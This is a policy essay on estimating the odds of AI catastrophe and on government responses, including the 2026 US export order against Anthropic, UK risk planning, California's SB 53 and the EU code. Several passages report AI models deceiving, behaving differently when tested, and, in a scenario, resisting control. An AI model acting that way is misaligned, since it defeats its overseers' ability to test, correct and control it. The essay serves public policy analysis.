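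In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) accepts that many of AI's new proofs are correct but remains sceptical about extinction. Forecasts of catastrophe often assume that AI will design better AI at an accelerating pace. Klainerman replies that today's systems pursue objectives that people give them, and that nobody has explained how this could produce new concepts like those of calculus or quantum mechanics. For comparison, biologists can make many components of a living cell but still cannot assemble a cell that sustains itself.

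This is a reasonable argument against one route to catastrophe, but it doesn't rule out others. People could use AI to make a biological weapon without the AI inventing a new science. It is also unclear whether improving AI requires a conceptual breakthrough on the scale of calculus, since a long series of ordinary improvements might be enough.

The question about self-copying AI is closer to what the sceptics wanted to see. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Axios also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. Whether such cases count depends on the question's exact wording, which asks about several abilities together, and on how readily each side accepts laboratory tests as evidence about the real world.

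### Who was right about AI progress

Both groups in the 2022 tournament underestimated how fast AI would improve, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with results on three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Result | Probability from AI experts | Probability from superforecasters |
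|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Four related results are a small sample, and the two groups were about equally accurate across the 38 tournament questions whose answers were known by 2025. Still, the four results are a reason not to automatically prefer superforecasters' judgment about AI.

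Mistakes about the pace of progress could explain much of the disagreement in the 2022 tournament, but only a little of the disagreement between the two groups of 2023. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert put the risk five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. If the same factor applied to the superforecasters of 2022, their 0.38% chance of extinction would become 1.9%, fairly close to the experts' 3%. Multiplying the 2023 sceptics' 0.12% by five gives only 0.6%, still far below the other group's 20%.

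Superforecasters have since raised their expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters made similar forecasts in a survey from April and May 2026. Asked when AI would outperform highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, if it does so this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. Both groups may still be underestimating the pace of progress. They expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR had measured a model at three hours and six minutes.

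### The case against using the probabilities

In September 2026 Darren Jones, a former British minister, cited Hubinger's figure in a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to seek an international treaty on AI, the radio station Gaydio reported. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not rely on figures like this. They start from the principle that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A forecaster can give odds for a horse race without explaining them, but a government that restricts AI has to justify the restriction to the people it disadvantages.

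Narayanan and Kapoor then consider what could justify a probability of extinction by AI. Insurers count past accidents among similar drivers, but extinction by AI has no similar past cases. A reliable theory could replace past cases, as physics partly does for asteroids, but no such theory exists for technological progress and politics, so forecasters are left with personal judgment. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that tournament participants gave, they found the kind of speculation that anyone might offer about superintelligent AI.

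Track records cannot show whose judgment to trust about such rare events, and averaging forecasts does not help if most forecasters share the same bias. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the bias is upwards. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in the AI safety community a high estimate can show commitment. Some scoring rules also heavily penalize forecasting a zero probability for something that then happens, which gives forecasters another reason to err on the high side.

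Finally, they warn that the stakes magnify the effect of any error in the estimates. With billions of lives at risk, even a 1% estimate could seem to justify stopping AI development. They want governments to reject such restrictions and choose policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They are more comfortable with forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, which people can check.

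Some people at AI companies share their reluctance to give numbers. Lila Ibrahim, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, told Fortune (2026) that the chance of extinction was "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess. Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance at 10% to 20% but calls such figures gut feelings.

### The replies

The main reply is that a government acts on some probability whether or not it states one, as with the measure in the running example. Suppose another measure, also costing $10 billion, would halve the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity, about 820 million people. If each life is worth $1.6 million, the value NASA's asteroid team used in 2003, the measure breaks even when that chance is about one in 65,000. Even the sceptics of 2023 put the chance of a worse outcome far higher, at 0.12%, or about one in 800. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk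 is a high risk."

This supports cheap measures much more than expensive ones. It also assumes that the measure works, and experts may know even less about that than about the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would probably make a catastrophe more likely. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the danger from AI, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader also argued that policies should still help if the risk turns out to be high.

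Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of this by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. This is a defensible political principle, but it doesn't follow from the unreliability of forecasts. It is also the opposite of the strong precautionary principle. Their test for good policies, that a policy should be worthwhile even if the risk is negligible, is stricter than it sounds. Few people would buy fire insurance if they applied the same test.

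Irving presents the 50% figure as a sign that the most basic debates are unresolved, and expects them to remain so until it is too late to change course. This is a good argument against waiting for certainty but a weaker one for 50%, because uncertainty about several separate steps can imply an overall probability well above or below one half.

Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a problem that affects both high and low estimates. Most forecasts include a guess about what people will do to prevent a catastrophe. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for the Earth, a forecaster might put the chance of impact near zero because she expected a mission to deflect it, but that would be no reason to cancel the mission. Three of the concerned participants in 2023 lowered their estimates for this kind of reason. If a minister then did less about the risk because the estimates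 were lower, part of the reason for the lower estimates would no longer hold.

A government would therefore learn more by asking experts to estimate the risk with and without a particular policy. Saeri and colleagues came close to this when they asked about a future with practical precautions and one without them, but their precautions were a general package.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a probability estimate alone does not justify an expensive restriction, and that surveys deserve little weight when they don't give reasons for the estimates. Axios noted in its report on the September debate that people inside a laboratory may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas a passenger told that an aeroplane had a 10% chance of crashing would not board. Lina Khan, while chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her estimate was only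 15%. A minister given such an estimate needs to know the reasons behind it before deciding which policies it justifies.

### Who gains from high and low estimates

Hubinger's warning came weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion, and some people called the warning fear marketing. Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. A company may gain if investors think its product is very powerful. But Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, which seems unlikely to attract investors.

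Safety researchers have a professional interest in others taking the danger seriously, since that brings jobs and grants. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, paid for the 2023 collaboration, and its staff recommended many of the concerned participants. An Australian bank funded Saeri and colleagues' study and reviewed its design, though they report that the bank did not influence the results. Some experts on their panel may work for organisations with a commercial or political interest in AI.

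People who give low estimates can have interests at stake too. Investors press AI companies to build quickly, and a widely accepted high estimate could lead to rules that slow them down. LeCun founded an AI company, AMI Labs. Klainerman has no AI product to protect, but is defending the future of mathematicians as well as disputing forecasts of extinction. He proposes a public-minded academic consortium to give researchers access to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor have a public position to defend, as do the people they criticise.

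In the gain-of-function dispute, the scientists who did the experiments generally gave the lower estimates of risk. AI is unusual because some of the people building it give high estimates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, and Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company, has put the risk as high as 20%.

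## What governments have done about AI catastrophe so far

Governments have begun to act on AI risk without adopting any of these probabilities. They base their main measures on things that are easier to observe, such as a reported weakness in one model, the computing power used to train a model, or a number of deaths.

| Measure | What starts it | Who decides | Evidence | What happens to disagreement |
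|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export order, June 2026 | A report that researchers had got round a model's safeguards | The Commerce Secretary | Unpublished | Private talks after the order |
| UK risk register | Regular review | The Cabinet Office and other departments | Research, workshops and expert challenge | AI gets no likelihood score |
| UK scenarios for 2030 | A department testing a policy | That department | Research and expert workshops | Five futures, none with a likelihood |
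| California's SB 53 | Training above a set amount of computing power | The developer | Mostly the developer's own tests | Each developer sets its own thresholds |
| EU code of practice | A model that the law treats as a systemic risk | The developer, under the European Commission's supervision | The developer's tests and some outside ones | Each developer sets its own limits, and the Commission can object |

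### The American export order of June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small number of trusted organisations that used it to defend computer systems. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

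According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got round Fable's safeguards and had the model identify weaknesses in software. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) explains that officials feared hostile users could do the same. In his letter to Anthropic, Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The government did not publish the letter, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) had to infer the likely legal basis from press reports.

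The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) later identified two legal grounds for the controls. One is a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security. The other applies when goods or software might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The Commerce Department had never used either to require a licence for every foreigner worldwide. It had also advised companies for years that using software remotely is not an export, and a bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress.

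Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) the same day. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that other models on the market could find the same weaknesses. It argued that applying this standard to every company would stop almost all new model releases. Anthropic wanted governments to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

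Talks the following Monday ended without agreement. According to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*, the department was willing to restore Fable if Anthropic dealt with the problem, but the two sides still disagreed about whether there was one. On 18 June, Rep. Liccardo's office questioned this new use of export law in its *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

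Meanwhile Anthropic reviewed the Amazon report with the government and Amazon, and found that many less capable models could identify the same weaknesses. In one case Fable had also shown how to exploit a weakness, and every other model Anthropic tried could do that too. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

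On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June he withdrew the order for both models. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said the department could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

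### Deciding without a published standard

There is a reasonable case for suspending a model first and testing it afterwards, because a dangerous model can do harm within days of its release and a government can reverse a suspension. Anthropic had also argued, when it introduced the first Mythos model, that the model was too dangerous to release broadly. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), thought the company had little reason to complain when a government believed it.

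Whether to suspend a model depends on how much danger the suspension removes, which Anthropic and the department never debated in public. Suppose, with invented figures, that withdrawing the models costs users $1 billion and the feared misuse would do $100 billion of damage. If the withdrawal removes all the danger, it is worthwhile when the chance of misuse is above 1%. If attackers can do nearly as well with other models, so that the withdrawal removes only a twentieth of the danger, the chance must be above 20%. Anthropic's evidence about other models was therefore highly relevant, and with a published standard both sides would have known whether it counted.

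The outcome did not settle who was right. Officials can point to the filter and new commitments Anthropic added, while Anthropic can point out that the department's own testers approved of the safeguards it had before the order. Most of what the public knows about the tests comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the answer. The government has published no technical account, and its letter of 26 June mentioned Anthropic's commitments "without elaborating", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

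Other developers had to guess what the government wanted. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on 26 June OpenAI released its newest model only to a short list of government-approved partners. Secrecy about the government's reasons encouraged suspicion about its motives. The Pentagon had already fallen out with Anthropic over the military use of its models, and Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on one company or extreme caution about national security. If officials had a good technical reason for the order, publishing even an outline of it would have helped them.

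In June 2026, nobody outside the government knew its threshold for acting on AI, and crossing it led to the withdrawal of a product with hundreds of millions of users. The asteroid network's 1% threshold, by comparison, was widely known before 2024 YR4 appeared, and crossing it led only to a notice. Under a similar standard for AI, the government could first request tests, then limit access for a few days, and order a full suspension only for more serious findings. According to Bove, Politico reported that officials had also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, so they may have tried a milder step.

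Anthropic has since proposed part of a standard, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each way round a model's safeguards on four questions:

- How much does it let an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much skill and effort does it take to use?
- How easily can someone find it?

This could do for AI safeguards roughly what the Torino scale does for asteroids. However, it would not specify what score justifies a government order, and it would be used to score the companies writing it, among others. Mayer Brown suggests the department could instead publish a control that lists the technical features it is worried about and applies to every developer.

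### Why AI is a chronic risk in Britain

The British government has mostly tried to prepare for several possible futures. Its risk register scores acute risks, which are distinct events that need an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. UK government guidance for 2026 instead lists AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antibiotic resistance. Chronic risks wear down the economy, security or way of life over many years.

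UK officials do not assign likelihoods to chronic risks. The government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, argues that ordinary probabilistic assessment works less well for dangers that last and affect many systems at once. For each of 26 chronic risks, officials reviewed the literature, asked experts to challenge it, held workshops about the future and mapped how the risk might affect other risks. The entry on AI covers biased decisions, lost jobs, disinformation, cyberattacks and the design of biological weapons. It does not mention loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

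This classification suits job losses, which build up gradually, but it is a poor fit for loss of control, which could become an emergency within days. Departments have to show how chronic risks affect acute ones, so a criminal cyberattack that uses AI can count under cyberattacks. But an emergency that AI causes without an attacker fits neither list well.

In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next national risk register would include loss-of-control scenarios. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), that the register already treated AI as a chronic risk and that the science department kept a separate AI risk register that included such scenarios. He did not say how likely the department thought these scenarios were or what would make it act. The new edition of the national register, published in July,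 still listed AI as a chronic risk.

The same member asked the science department how the government coordinated its preparations for loss of control. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) acknowledged that many experts took the possibility seriously. The answer described research by the AI Security Institute and a fund of up to £27 million for work on making AI systems follow people's goals. This research is useful, but it is not an emergency plan, and the answer named no body that would coordinate one. The minister added that the government would legislate where evidence showed serious gaps. That puts the burden of proof on those who want a law, but the minister did not specify how much evidence they need.

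### Five futures without probabilities

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offered departments a common set of futures for testing their policies.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | The same | Attackers misuse widely available models |
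| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | An economic boom, with people still overseeing most tasks |
| Transformation Economy | The same | Many people lose their jobs, and most profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI systems with hidden goals resist control |

The office used a method it had developed in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They picked five uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and how far countries would cooperate, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. The team removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five most varied and informative. The 2026 edition treats job losses as a sixth uncertainty.

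An expert who thought Take-Off had a 1% chance and one who thought it had a 50% chance could both have voted to include it, so the method is good at keeping a disputed catastrophe under consideration. The office put likelihoods outside the scope of its work, so the inclusion of five scenarios doesn't mean they are equally likely. Like the British climate storylines, the set can help a department find policies that cope with several futures, but it can't help the department decide how much to spend on any one of them.

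The scenarios also assume that the British government does nothing new, so they avoid a problem with many forecasts of AI catastrophe, which include a guess about how well governments will respond. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) reports that departments should also ask what they would need to monitor to know which future was approaching. Good warning signs could become triggers for action if someone also agreed how to respond to them. In the Take-Off scenario, AI passes human experts from 2029, which would leave little time to negotiate a response then.

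The UK government's warnings about AI have become stronger. In 2023 it wrote that it could not rule out an existential threat from AI, but that many experts considered one highly unlikely. In 2026 the Government Office for Science warned in its key findings of "potentially even existential harms" if governments did not intervene, and those findings no longer mentioned the sceptical experts. Neither document gives a probability, so readers can't tell how much expert opinion changed between the two.

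### The International AI Safety Report

Governments also share a summary of the science. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes the International AI Safety Report, and more than 30 countries support it, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. The report reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do and how it might cause harm. It leaves policy recommendations to governments. This keeps risk assessment separate from risk management.

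Where experts disagree, the International AI Safety Report describes the range of opinion in words and does not pool their probabilities. The first edition, in January 2025, said that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. The 2026 edition again describes wide disagreement about the likelihood, and finds that current systems could not cause loss of control.

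The report at least tells ministers that experts disagree, which is better than the advice President Ford received in 1976, when his advisers presented a consensus and left out their differences. But a word like "modest" can hide large differences, and the report doesn't show how many experts hold each view or which evidence divides them. It could keep the descriptions and add a table of anonymous estimates for a few precisely defined events.

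### California's definition of catastrophe

California legislators avoided the dispute about probabilities in Senate Bill 53 by defining catastrophe as an amount of harm. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, Senate Bill 1047, in 2024.

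AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

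The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and then follow it. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. All developers of covered models, whatever their revenue, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

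Developers set the thresholds in their own frameworks. Two companies could test equally capable models, reach opposite conclusions and both comply. Outsiders can compare the published frameworks, but no official has to decide which company is right. The law also sets no probability at which a risk becomes "foreseeable and material", so a company whose experts disagree about whether a risk is 5% or 0.01% can choose which estimate to use.

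SB 53 is clearer than the June order about publicly available information. It excludes information that people can already get from public sources other than general-purpose AI models, so a developer could not excuse dangerous information by showing that a rival's model would supply it too. This prevents a race in which each company justifies its model by pointing to the others', but it does not account for how little danger withdrawing one model might remove.

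The high threshold of harm also leaves gaps. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover a hacking incident involving OpenAI. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, called this a mistake. Most reportable incidents involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. An AI system that broke into a company's computers but hurt nobody could easily fall outside the law, even though a state that wants to prevent catastrophes can learn most from smaller failures.

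By late 2026 California had added a voluntary scheme for approved auditors and a register of AI auditors, which starts in 2029. Neither requires a developer to have an audit, and nothing yet sets a standard a model must meet before release (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). In September Governor Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on compulsory outside checks, auditors inside companies and emergency shutdown. He announced the next steps on 18 November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state's attorney general and a state senator have also introduced a bill to slow AI development, according to CBS News (*California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026). New York and Illinois have also passed laws on the most powerful models (AEI, *Regulating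 the Frontier*, 2026).

### The European code

The European Union's AI Act defines a "systemic risk" as one that comes from the abilities of the most capable models, has a significant effect on the Union's market, public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and can spread widely. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

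The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, gives companies one way to meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, and companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. Signatories must always assess four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, the company defines measurable levels of risk, explains which it would accept, and allows a safety margin for uncertainty. It may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It must also bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when it can't find qualified ones.

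As in California, the company chooses its own limits, but European officials can challenge the result. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover (or €15 million, if that is more), and restrict or recall a model. An independent scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a specific danger, so people outside the company have a recognised way to warn officials who can act. The safety margin is a sensible response to disagreement, but the code does not set its size, so companies and the Commission will have to argue about that case by case.

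### Proposals still under debate

In November, Amodei, whose company had lost two products in June because of an unexplained order, published a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators stationed inside AI companies, and would let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his plan would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

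The wait allows time to gather information, like the weeks in which astronomers observed 2024 YR4 before planning a mission. It helps only if somebody has the authority to act on the test results, and the power to block training would provide that authority. The government would still need to decide in advance which results are bad enough to act on, or it would be negotiating under pressure again. The delay could also let competitors in countries without the rule catch up. If a company would otherwise produce a much stronger model every six months, and could do nothing useful during the wait, a 90-day delay would stretch the cycle to nine months.

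David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that an established company was shaping the rules for its own benefit. Sacks had earlier accused Anthropic of using fear for the same purpose, according to Kahn. The charge is plausible in part, because a large company can pay for evaluators and withstand months of delay more easily than a small one. After the June order, Anthropic also offered staff and computing power to the government for testing, which could leave officials dependent on a company they are supposed to judge.

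However, no one can tell from Amodei's motives how dangerous the next model will be. Legislators can exempt smaller companies, as California did with its revenue threshold, and can pay for testers who don't depend on the developers. The proposed powers would also apply to Anthropic, which already knows how damaging a suspension is. That is only weak evidence of good faith, since a predictable legal process would suit the company much better than another surprise letter.

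Britain wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham called for such an agreement on 30 November 2026 and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. A parliamentary committee had called in September for a British AI bill, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

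Governments can support human control without agreeing on the chance of losing it, which is probably why the principle appeals to a prime minister who needs many signatures. But they will disagree when they apply it. If an AI system runs a power grid faster than its operators can follow, but they can still switch it off, one government may call that human control and another may not. The disclosure and independent checks would matter more than the principle in such a case, if the Compact specifies who does the checking and what a country must do after a bad result. The G20 works by consensus, so one reluctant member could keep those details out.

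## Which procedures carry over to AI policy

Many of the earlier procedures worked because the danger had some feature that made it easier to manage. Astronomers could wait for another night's observations, and a health ministry could buy masks without asking any other country. AI lacks some of these advantages, so a procedure that worked for asteroids may fail for AI even if officials copy it faithfully.

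### Six conditions

| Condition | Where it held | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts share a model of the danger | Asteroid orbits | Whether the AMOC has one stable state or two |
| Uncertainty shrinks before the deadline | The asteroid 2024 YR4 | Gain-of-function research since 2014 |
| An observable warning leaves time to act | Sea-level rise on the Thames | Collapse of the AMOC |
| Advisers are independent of whoever creates the risk | Asteroid astronomers | Virologists who do the experiments |
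| One state can act alone | Buying pandemic vaccine | Iceland's wish to prevent an AMOC collapse |
| The government can reverse the measure | The research pause of 2014 | Forty million swine flu vaccinations |

AI experts do not share a model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), based on workshops with more than 300 people, describes three camps. One considers AI overhyped and compares it to cryptocurrencies. Another considers it a powerful but normal technology that institutions will absorb over decades, as they did electricity. The third expects systems that act on their own and may escape human control, and draws comparisons from evolution and pandemics. Each camp can fit most new evidence into its own view. For example, one camp may see a failed deployment as proof of hype, while another sees a temporary setback. Experts come closer to sharing a model for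 cyberattacks. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that intrusions are common enough for analysts to collect statistics and trace the steps of an attack.

Uncertainty about what AI can do often shrinks within months, as new models are tested. Uncertainty about whether very capable AI would escape control shrinks much more slowly. Lohn cites evidence that models kept up a deception 85% of the time, but experts still don't know when a model would start deceiving people or how society would respond. Governments also don't know how long they can wait for better evidence. If AI spreads gradually over decades, they can wait, but if it advances suddenly within a few years, they probably can't.

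Officials can look for warnings in tests of dangerous abilities, but some models behave differently when they detect a test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls behaviour that undermines human control both a major practical problem for safety testing and an early warning of loss of control. Officials get a clearer warning of misuse by people, because the best models anyone can download are, by the same paper's estimate, 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If a closed model can help someone break into a hospital's computers, the public may well have a similar tool within a year, which is enough time to patch a lot of software but not to build a vaccine factory.

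AI companies know most about their own models and control access to them, so the best-informed advisers are rarely independent. Some of these advisers still give alarming estimates of the danger, so their lack of independence does not always bias them towards reassurance. Outsiders have interests too. The Future of Life Institute, which paid for *Converging Risks*, called in October 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The Federation wants agencies to have enough in-house expertise to judge technical claims without relying entirely on companies.

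One state can protect its own hospitals and power grid, but it can't stop other states from building AI. It can usually reverse a restriction, as the United States did when it withdrew its June 2026 export order after 18 days, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. A long pause is only partly reversible, because lifting it cannot recover a lost lead or bring back patients who died waiting for a treatment that AI would have helped to find.

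### Eight procedures

| Procedure | Workable AI version | What would break it | How the failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation with published dissent | Estimates for precisely defined events, with and without a named policy | A panel drawn mostly from one camp or one employer | Leaving out one group changes the answer greatly |
| Range-preserving assessment | Separate ratings of the evidence for and against a catastrophe | Officials treat the top of the range as a forecast | Ministers quote a single number |
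| Several planning scenarios | One team writes AI emergencies and another estimates their likelihood and cost | Every scenario resembles a past incident | A real emergency fits none of the plans |
| Project review | Outside review before the largest training runs and releases | Reviewers see only the developer's evidence | Reviewers pass a model with a flaw that officials planted |
| Paid-for information | Tests whose results would change a named policy | Models hide what they can do, or results come too late | Policy stays the same whatever the tests find |
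| Fixed triggers | Set test results lead to a notice, then limited access, then a halt | Abilities arrive faster than governments can respond | A model causes harm without having set off any trigger |
| Break-even analysis | A published threshold for each measure, under several assumptions | Nobody knows how much risk the measure removes | A small change in one guess reverses the advice |
| Pauses | A verified pause by the leading states, with an end date and a research plan | A rival carries on in secret, or the research stalls | Inspectors find undeclared chips, or the pause ends with the same questions open |

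Elicitation is the easiest procedure to transfer because it doesn't require experts to share a model, and it helps reveal where their models differ. It does require advisers with different interests. No procedure in the table needs all six conditions, but fixed triggers and pauses depend on the conditions that AI meets least well.

### Asking how strong the evidence is

Lohn proposes that officials preserve the range of expert opinion by asking only two more questions. Besides asking for the probability of a catastrophe, they would ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

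Lohn illustrates the difference with a six-sided die of which someone has seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. The known star supports a one-in-six confidence in rolling a star, which Lohn calls Belief. The three hidden faces could also have stars, so the chance could be as high as four in six, which Lohn calls Plausibility. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is ignorance. Someone who assumes that the hidden faces are like the visible ones would put the probability at one in three.

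An expert divides a total of 1 among certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is then C, Plausibility is C + I, and the probability is C ÷ (C + N). Lohn applies this to the sceptics and the concerned group of 2023 and shows that they could in principle have had the same Belief, even though their initial estimates differed by a factor of 250.

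| | C | N | I | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 99.85% | 25% |

These two people agree about the evidence for a catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. The real groups' arguments suggest to Lohn that they disagreed about both. But nobody had asked them questions that would show how much of the gap came from each disagreement. A minister would want to know, because if the worry comes mainly from a lack of evidence for safety, research on safety could reduce it.

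The two questions are worth adding to any survey, but the formulas for combining the answers are less useful. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is certainty that nothing will happen, their combined Belief is 3% or 4%, depending on the formula. Lohn acknowledges that the methods can give strange and varied results. Plausibility is close to 100% for almost anything that experts know little about, and Lohn suggests that such alarming figures may motivate more aggressive policy. Acting on high Plausibility alone would repeat Mathews's mistake of 1976, when he treated the inability to rule out a pandemic as a sufficient reason to act.

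### Separating the story from the odds

British departments both write and score the scenarios for their own risks. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving these jobs to different people, an idea taken from American terrorism insurance. A federal programme sends insurers a detailed account of a hypothetical attack and asks what it would cost them. One account describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

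For AI, an agency or institute would write a similarly detailed scenario. Insurance underwriters would then estimate how likely it is and how much damage it would do. The agency would publish both the scenario and the estimates, revise its figure for the total risk, and start on another scenario. One example in *Dark Speculation* begins with a terrorist who uses AI to design a nerve agent and ends on the New York subway. Because the scenario describes every step, planners can look for points where someone could have intervened, for instance by noticing the terrorist's requests to the model.

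Separating the people who write scenarios from the underwriters who judge their probability is meant to restrain both complacency and alarm. Writing scenarios draws attention to dangers with no precedent, which British planners missed when they modelled a new coronavirus only on SARS. Underwriters who did not help write a frightening scenario can more easily say that its probability is close to zero.

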